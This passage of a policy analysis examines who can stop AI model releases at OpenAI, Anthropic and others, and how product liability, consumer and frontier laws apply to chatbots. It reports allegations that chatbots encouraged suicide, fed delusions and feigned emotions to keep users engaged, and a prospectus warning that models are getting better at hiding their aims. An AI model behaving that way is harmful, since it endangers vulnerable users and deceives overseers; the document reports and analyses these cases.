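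The details of the proposals make the charge of regulatory capture less convincing. Lehane wants the rules to apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories, not to startups or small developers. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with the rules should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite. Legislators could still change these details, so the charge is worth checking again against any bill that reaches a vote.

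Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection, which doesn't assume bad faith. He argues that the public can't rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, because a company's moral concerns and financial interests don't coincide. He notes that Amodei's worries led him to ask for a slowdown but not to delay Anthropic's share sale. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR's evaluators have no such power over Anthropic, which let them in voluntarily.

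## Who inside a company can stop a release

Unlike METR's evaluators, the people who can stop a release work for the company or sit on one of its boards. To use that power, they have to hear about a launch beforehand and keep their positions after saying no. OpenAI's directors heard about ChatGPT too late to stop its release in 2022, and most of the directors who dismissed the chief executive in 2023 lost their seats.

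### What each control can do

| Control | Who chooses its members | What it sees | Power over a release | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Managers | The model and its test results | Can fail a model on a launch-blocking test | OpenAI's researchers found GPT-6.1 Astra unfit, and the company dropped it |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | Test results and planned safeguards | Recommends | None made public |
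| Chief executive | The board | Whatever staff report | Decides | Several delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Briefings from the company | Can halt a release | None made public |
| OpenAI's non-profit board | Its own directors | Whatever executives report | Can replace the company's directors | Dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days |
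| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Notice of some major decisions, and certain risk reports | Elects most directors and must approve some risk reports | Has elected directors, with no known veto |

Safety teams know a model best, but the leaders they might have to oppose control their budgets and their jobs. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that Altman or someone standing in for him makes the final decision at OpenAI. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough.

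In the known cases where OpenAI or Anthropic chose to hold back a model, the executives who held it back could also have released it. These cases show that executives sometimes choose caution, but not that anyone could have stopped them if they had wanted to go ahead.

Both companies are now public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. This status doesn't give anyone a veto. It protects directors who put safety first from investor lawsuits, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) points out, but it does much less to restrain directors who don't. Under Delaware law, shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed company can sue over how its directors balance these interests, but users can't, even when the company's conduct affects them.

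### What OpenAI's directors were told

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business when ChatGPT came out and had the formal power to stop any product. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then a director, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of the launch and learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

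Toner also complained about a test of GPT-4. A joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel, the deployment safety board, was supposed to approve such tests. In late 2022 Microsoft tried the unreleased model on Bing users in India without the panel's approval. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, the directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway just after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned the test.

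Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the 2023 crisis, replied to Toner's criticism in The Economist. They wrote that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events.

The model's age, which Taylor and Summers cite in their reply, explains why nobody thought to tell the board. But it is a poor defence of a consumer launch, because the main change in November 2022 was who was using the model.

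### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back four days after his dismissal.

The employees had several reasons to want Altman back. Many were loyal to him, and the directors had barely explained their decision. Staff were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

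Fortune lists safety concerns among the reported reasons for the dismissal, but an independent review that ended in March 2024 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust instead. The two explanations are related, because a board that doesn't believe what the chief executive tells it about safety reviews can't oversee safety, even if no particular product alarms it.

Some of those involved later testified under oath in a lawsuit that Musk, a co-founder, brought against the company over its turn to profit. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified in October 2025 about his 52-page memo to the independent directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever acknowledged that much of the memo's evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of it with the other people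 involved.

In testimony the jury saw in 2026, Murati said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model from the deployment safety board's review. If she is right, someone could avoid a formal review by telling staff that it did not apply.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but almost everyone who could build and run OpenAI's models was ready to work for Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI's computing power. A future board might do better, because these directors gave the staff very little evidence for their decision and did not prepare Microsoft for the news. Employees would also probably accept a delay to one model more readily than the loss of a popular chief executive.

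### Departures after the crisis

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling very powerful AI with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The year before, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do.

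OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups. Less than two weeks after Leike's resignation, it created the Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. Altman left that September, which made the committee more independent.

Later departures were less hostile. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for very powerful AI, left in October 2024. He said that neither the company nor any other frontier laboratory was ready, and that he wanted more freedom to publish. Andrea Vallone, who led work on how ChatGPT should answer people in distress, left around the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic. OpenAI lost her expertise while families were suing it over that subject, though her move doesn't show that she was unhappy with its safeguards.

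### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI planned to end the non-profit's control of its business, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the final arrangement, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

The attorneys general's conditions require the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security matters. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without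 a vote.

These conditions are an improvement on 2022, when the directors had to either dismiss the chief executive or accept the company's assurances. The committee can now stop the release of a single model.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever done so. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025, citing confidentiality. The public record would look the same whether the committee had quietly forced changes to several models or had never objected to anything.

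Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap, it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's wealth also depends on the company. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of about $1.4 trillion, the foundation's stake would be worth more than $350 billion, so a delay that cut the share price by 1% would cost it over $3.5 billion.

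### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic lets trustees who own none of the company choose most of its directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, describes how it works.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, lists AI safety first among the fields of expertise for trustees. The four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's foundation, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

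For years outsiders couldn't judge the strength of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust because the company kept the trust's terms private. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders could apparently override or abolish it. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus.

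Anthropic's trust elects four of the seven directors, but it has full control over only three of those seats. When it chooses someone for the fourth, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let the employees vote, 凤凰网 reports. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

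The founders' votes fill the other three seats, so employees could decide which side has a majority. In 2023, OpenAI's staff settled who ran the company by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff have a formal vote, and those who own shares may gain from a quick release. Some of them are also among the people most worried about the technology.

In October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty, so the trust had elected only three of the six serving directors. The charter in force at the start of that month gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

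The trust also has something close to a veto when Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models already create similar risks. In that case, Sharma reports, both the board and the trust must approve the company's risk report. Competition makes this excuse especially tempting. But somebody has to decide when the company is relying on it, and Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets both approvals before going ahead.

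No disagreement between the trust and Anthropic's managers has become public. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to pause training. Its policy required the board's approval after consultation with the trust, and neither prevented the change. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion that month, and that SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, had already lowered the company's rating from "moderate" to "weak" after it loosened its policy in 2024. The directors and trustees may have agreed with Anthropic's reasons.

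A trust that never gives in could also do harm. Fortune compares these arrangements with Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. That board stopped sales in Israeli-occupied territory, and seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings in response. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune that the board could do whatever it wanted and nobody could easily remove it. Trustees who choose their own successors could be just as hard to correct if they made a bad decision about AI.

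### What the stock-market listing changed

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's founders would get extra votes for the first time, to protect them from outside shareholders. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. A single special share now gives the seven founders control of 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but not on the trust's directors.

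This power doesn't depend on how much of the company the founders own. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that they could give away 98% of their shares and keep it. The special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the special share's votes follow the split among public shareholders.

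Investors therefore can't vote out a board for delaying a model, which removes one common source of commercial pressure, but they also can't remove a board for being reckless. To enforce the trust's terms in court, an outside investor must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year beforehand and must keep them throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, a tenth of the whole company would be worth $150 billion. The requirement excludes some shares, so the actual stake would be smaller, but very few investors could meet it.

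Anthropic tells investors that it decides about each model individually and may delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors elected by the trust, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it may become harder to measure how well its models behave, because they are getting better at hiding their aims. A committee with a veto can use it well only if the tests it sees are reliable.

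Sharma suggests asking the finance chief to work out the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, about an eighth of the $131 billion in cash he says it had before the listing. Delaying a model for 90 days would cost far less than a quarter's revenue, since customers would keep paying for existing models. Anthropic could easily afford one delay, but it would struggle to slow down for years because it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

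Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down much unless the whole industry did. A month later, the company unilaterally postponed a training run by six weeks. That is some evidence against his reading, though six weeks is a short delay. The harder test may come after the founders leave, when the trust will have the most influence over the board.

### Google, Meta and xAI

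At Google, Meta and xAI, no trust or foundation limits the controlling owners' power over the product. Google's founders hold just over half of the votes at its parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's. xAI began as a benefit corporation but gave up that status by 2024, and it belongs to SpaceX, which Musk controls. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended without an agreement.

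All three companies can still refuse to release a model. Google held back LaMDA although no trust required it to. But when ChatGPT changed Google's interests, no independent body had the power to object to the launch of Bard.

Internal review can also approve harmful rules. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's rules let its chatbots hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta removed the passages that allowed these conversations after Reuters asked about them.

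### How much weight to give former staff

Much of the evidence about these decisions comes from people who left or spoke anonymously. A tester can know how many days the team had and what it found, but usually not why an executive went ahead. Toner knew firsthand what the board heard about ChatGPT, but knew much less about how carefully engineers had tested it.

The number of public critics doesn't measure how common their view is inside a company. In a company of 3,000 people, the public would hear from 30 critics if 1% of employees thought it neglected safety and all of them talked to reporters, or if 20% thought so and one in twenty of them talked. The same goes for the anonymous employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026.

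Several accounts may also rest on one person's evidence. Where Sutskever's memo relied on what Murati had told him, the memo and her testimony count as one source. Her testimony is still stronger evidence than a remark to a reporter, because lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can question the witness.

Some witnesses now run or work for OpenAI's rivals, so they benefit if it looks bad. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning, Sutskever and Murati each founded an AI company, and Musk's company sells a competing chatbot. But a researcher who thinks OpenAI neglects safety would naturally move to a company that seems more careful, so joining a rival doesn't show that the criticism is insincere. Current employees who defend OpenAI usually own shares in it, so their accounts call for equal caution.

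Statements are more credible when the speaker gives something up to make them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he would lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Vox then revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign such agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and the company released former staff from the terms. In July 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included similar promises, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

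### What protects whistleblowers

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet covered by law. They asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let them go public if no such process existed.

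California partly filled this gap with a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed. In the European Union, existing whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

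The California law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It probably covers an engineer who discovers that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but probably not one who discovers that a new chatbot version makes lonely people more dependent on it, even if the total harm across a billion users would be larger. The second engineer would have to show that the company was breaking another law.

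Anthropic's stock market listing gives its staff another way to raise concerns, because American law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that it tests every model before release and then seriously misled them about those tests, an employee who reported it might be protected, although the law was written to protect investors rather than users.

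## Legal duties of a mass-market chatbot and of a frontier model

Two kinds of law can apply to the same chatbot model. Consumer law applies because a company offers a product to the public and advertises it, and it covers complaints such as a parent's that their child became dependent on ChatGPT. Frontier law applies because a company trained a model with an enormous amount of computing power, and it covers concerns such as an engineer's warning that the model could help someone build a weapon. The strictest duties under frontier law usually fall on very large companies.

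| Law | What triggers it | Main duty | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US product liability (state law) | A product injures someone | Design it safely and warn of its dangers | Injured people and their families | Damages |
| US state consumer protection laws | Selling or advertising to the public | Do not deceive customers | State attorneys general, and often customers | Court orders and fines, up to $10,000 per violation in Texas |
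| California's SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot | Have a suicide protocol and protect known minors | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | 45 million monthly EU users and formal designation | Assess and reduce risks to society | European Commission | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product, including software, harms someone | Compensate them | Injured people | Damages |
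| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
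| EU AI Act, strictest rules for general-purpose models | Usually training with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both thresholds. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below both. A company could offer the smaller model to a billion people without triggering SB 53, but consumer law would apply in full. In the EU, the Commission can also place a smaller model under the strictest rules, partly on the basis of how many people use it.

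The penalties also scale differently with the number of people affected. If a Texas court found that OpenAI had deceived a million Texans and counted each as a violation, the maximum fine would be $10 billion. Under SB 53, the maximum fine for a false statement about catastrophic risk is $1 million, which is about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

### Defective designs, missing warnings and misleading advertising

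A design defect is a fault in the plan of a product, so every copy has it. California courts accept two methods of proving one. The injured person can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Or they can show that its design caused the injury, and the company must then show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The parents of Adam Raine rely on the first method, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

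Design claims usually rest on strict liability, meaning the company can owe damages even if it was careful. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to prove carelessness. Strict liability generally covers products but not services, so companies have a strong reason to describe a chatbot as a service.

A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that it knew or should have known about and that customers would not expect. OpenAI disclosed on its blog that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but few people having those conversations would have read it. A notice inside ChatGPT would reach more of them. However, someone who is suicidal may not be able to act on a warning, so the product's design matters more than the warning.

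A state suing over deceptive marketing usually has to show that something the company told the public was likely to mislead customers about a matter important to them. It doesn't have to show that the claim led to any particular injury, so it can win more easily than a bereaved family can.

### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. She also sued Google and Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had earlier pressed Google to release LaMDA.

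Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case. It compared the lawsuit to failed ones over songs, films and video games, and argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive a chatbot's words. It also argued that product liability law does not cover services or intangible ideas, according to the motion quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

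Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. Futurism reports that she wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She dismissed a claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but allowed the claims about defective design and failure to warn. She treated the app as a product for claims where the alleged fault lay in the app itself rather than in the ideas it expressed.

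That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly part of the app. But when a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, the harmful part is what it writes, which is largely a result of how the company trained it.

Judge Conway rejected the free-speech defence only at that stage of the case (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*). Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* likewise reports that she declined to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, which supports the families, less accurately takes the ruling to mean that the output is not protected because no human intended to express it. FIRE, a free-speech group, filed its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) because it wanted a higher court to take up the issue.

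The parties settled in January 2026 on confidential terms. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court had not reached the merits and considers it an open question whether a chatbot is a product. Other judges can adopt Conway's reasoning but do not have to.

### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that the Raine case be coordinated with other California lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Most of the cases concern adults. Of the eight cases the plaintiffs described in their request for coordination, five involved deaths, and only two of the people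 who died were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman. One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son, Mathias, died in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticized ancient suicides, and helped Mathias schedule social media posts to appear after his death. If this is accurate, it happened after OpenAI reported large improvements in how its models answer suicidal people.

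In the February order, the court decided only that one judge should manage the cases together, not whether ChatGPT is a product, whether it is defective or whether it caused anyone's death.

Two other California rulings from April 2026 were limited. In one, a federal judge found that a similar case in state court was not enough reason to pause or dismiss a lawsuit over a murder-suicide, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In the other, a woman said that ChatGPT had fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he was using it to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May. The order shows that a court can quickly require a specific safeguard for someone who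 may not use the chatbot, before deciding the larger questions about liability.

### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service. In the Florida State University case, it also relies on the First Amendment. That defence is serious where ChatGPT gave somebody public information, but less convincing where the alleged fault is a missing parental alert or a decision to train a model on users' approval.

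Meta and YouTube made similar arguments when they were sued over harm to a young user, saying that the First Amendment and Section 230's immunity for users' posts barred the claims. On 9 June 2026, a California judge refused to overturn the jury's verdict that they were liable. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* warns that courts may treat chatbots differently and that appeals courts still have to address both defenses.

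Causation may be OpenAI's best defence. In the Raine case, the company points to suicidal thoughts that began years before Adam used ChatGPT. A civil court generally asks whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not contributed to the death, and a product can do a great deal of harm without meeting that standard in any one case.

Suppose a million vulnerable people use a chatbot, and 100 of them would die by suicide in a year without it. If the chatbot raises the number to 150, it has caused 50 deaths. But nobody can tell from these numbers which 50, so each of the 150 families can show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused the death. All 150 families could lose their cases, because they would meet the required standard only if the chatbot more than doubled the number of deaths.

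Families therefore need evidence about the individual, so both sides fight over the transcripts. When a chatbot talks someone out of telling his mother what he plans, it leaves much better evidence than when it slightly worsens a million people's moods. Statistical evidence of that wider harm would also have to come mostly from OpenAI's own A/B tests.

### The lawsuits by American states

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged safety failings. According to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, the state alleges that OpenAI and Altman marketed the chatbot as safe and reliable, including for children, and failed to warn that it could be dangerous. The state also accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters.

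On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, Bernard and Hendrix report. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also say that OpenAI rushed releases with too little safety testing, and they cite the break-in at Hugging Face. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tested autonomous agents.

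The states use OpenAI's safety promises as evidence against it. They describe its non-profit origins, its unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research and its app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as parts of a façade. The age ratings are probably the most useful to their case, because parents see them when deciding whether a child may install the app, while few parents would have chosen a chatbot because of a pledge about computing power.

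The states coordinated the eight lawsuits and used the same lawyers and long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent judgements of the evidence. Some of the evidence may also be out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that this version is any safer, and Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. A better product would not excuse earlier false claims, but it would affect which changes a court should order.

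Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October under its deceptive trade practices law and a law on children's online safety. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a claim that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions to win users' trust and keep them engaged. According to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026), the state wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and to appoint an expert who would have to approve new models. This outside expert could block releases, which evaluators such as METR cannot do. Texas also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

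The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate at the time. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was supporting his campaign. This is a reason to read Paxton's language sceptically, but his motives don't change what OpenAI's internal documents contain.

OpenAI says it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and add safeguards, and that it has built protections for children. It told Smalley that it wants to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". Common rules would address a real problem, since a teenager barred from ChatGPT can open Grok. But OpenAI's support for such rules doesn't answer the charge that it misled its own customers.

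### The federal inquiry and California's companion law

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer law in the United States, opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children and teenagers. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm before and after release, how they enforce age limits, and how they make money from engagement. The agency issued the orders under its power to study an industry and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The answers could still be valuable because they would show whether the staff responsible for growth and those responsible for children's safety use the same measurements.

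California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems with humanlike responses that can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. A company must tell users that they are talking to a machine if they could reasonably think otherwise. It must also have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and referring people at risk to crisis services. When the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

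The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT can write code, but people also confide in it. The law's definition depends on what a system can do rather than what most people use it for, so a court could reasonably decide that it covers ChatGPT, even though personal reflection makes up only about 2% of ChatGPT messages.

Some of the duties apply only if a company knows a user's age, which gives it a reason not to check carefully. The duty to have a suicide procedure is stronger because it applies to every user. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that a chatbot attracts distressed people, that it detects them reliably, or that it refers people who don't need help, such as novelists researching a plot. The state will therefore need more than the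 count to judge the safeguards.

### European consumer law

The EU's Digital Services Act has the clearest rule based on scale. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated "very large". It must then assess the risks its service creates, reduce them, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These risks include serious harm to minors and to people's mental wellbeing.

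OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, more than two and a half times the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. But the act's strictest duties begin only four months after the Commission formally designates a service, and in early 2026 it was still examining ChatGPT. Lawmakers wrote the act for services that store or find other people's material, whereas ChatGPT mostly writes its own. ChatGPT's web search fits the definition of a search engine fairly well, but the definition is a poor fit for conversations about personal problems such as loneliness, which may be the riskier use.

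The new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, which settles for Europe the question holding up the California cases. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A substantial update counts as a new product, so chatbots that change models every few months should come under the directive quickly. People can claim for medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury.

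The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. If someone presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the evidence makes likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. In the example with 150 deaths, a one-in-three chance would probably still be too low, but a family with a disturbing transcript would be more likely to win than under ordinary rules.

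### What frontier laws require

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

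California can punish a developer for breaking the framework it wrote for itself or for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no test that a model must pass. Outsiders can check whether a developer keeps its commitments, as the Midas Project did when it accused OpenAI of not publishing promised risk assessments. Developers also have a reason to promise only what they are sure to deliver.

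New York's RAISE Act is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU's rules for general-purpose models go further. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attack and reduce the risks they find. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, run its own evaluations, and restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a standard way to show that they comply.

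In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian law and the European code. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, the company will not release it without further safeguards, and it must record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

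Manipulation is the least developed part of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI has detailed tiers for cyberattacks and weapons, but it calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. Its examples are influence operations and election interference. They don't include a chatbot discouraging a lonely person from seeing friends, though that is manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word.

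### How 52 deaths can fall below the catastrophe threshold

Much like SB 53, the framework classifies harm as severe if a model contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

If a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week among the 1.8 million users who show signs of suicidal planning, 52 people would die in a year. Each death would follow a separate conversation and count as a separate incident, so none would come close to the threshold. A model that helped someone kill 51 people in an afternoon would meet it.

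The same applies to financial losses. If 0.1% of 1.2 billion users each lost $1,000 by following bad tax advice, they would lose $1.2 billion in total, but in 1.2 million separate incidents.

A lawyer could argue that one faulty update is a single incident, however many conversations it affects. That argument might work under the framework's general wording but would probably fail under SB 53. The law also requires the model to have given expert-level help with certain weapons, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control, and a model that flatters suicidal people does none of these.

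Catastrophes warrant a separate law because lawsuits cannot compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic, so the developer has to act before release. Individual deaths matter just as much to the people involved, but courts have long experience with them. However, consumer law mostly applies only after someone has been hurt. SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk of a biological attack in advance, but neither it nor SB 243 requires a similar assessment of emotional reliance, although a billion people may use the model on its first day.

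The European rules are less divided. Under the AI Act, one death or serious harm to one person's health can count as a serious incident, which the developer of a model with systemic risk must report. Fifty-two deaths could therefore lead to 52 reports to the same office, which could then notice the pattern.

### Whether liability makes chatbots safer

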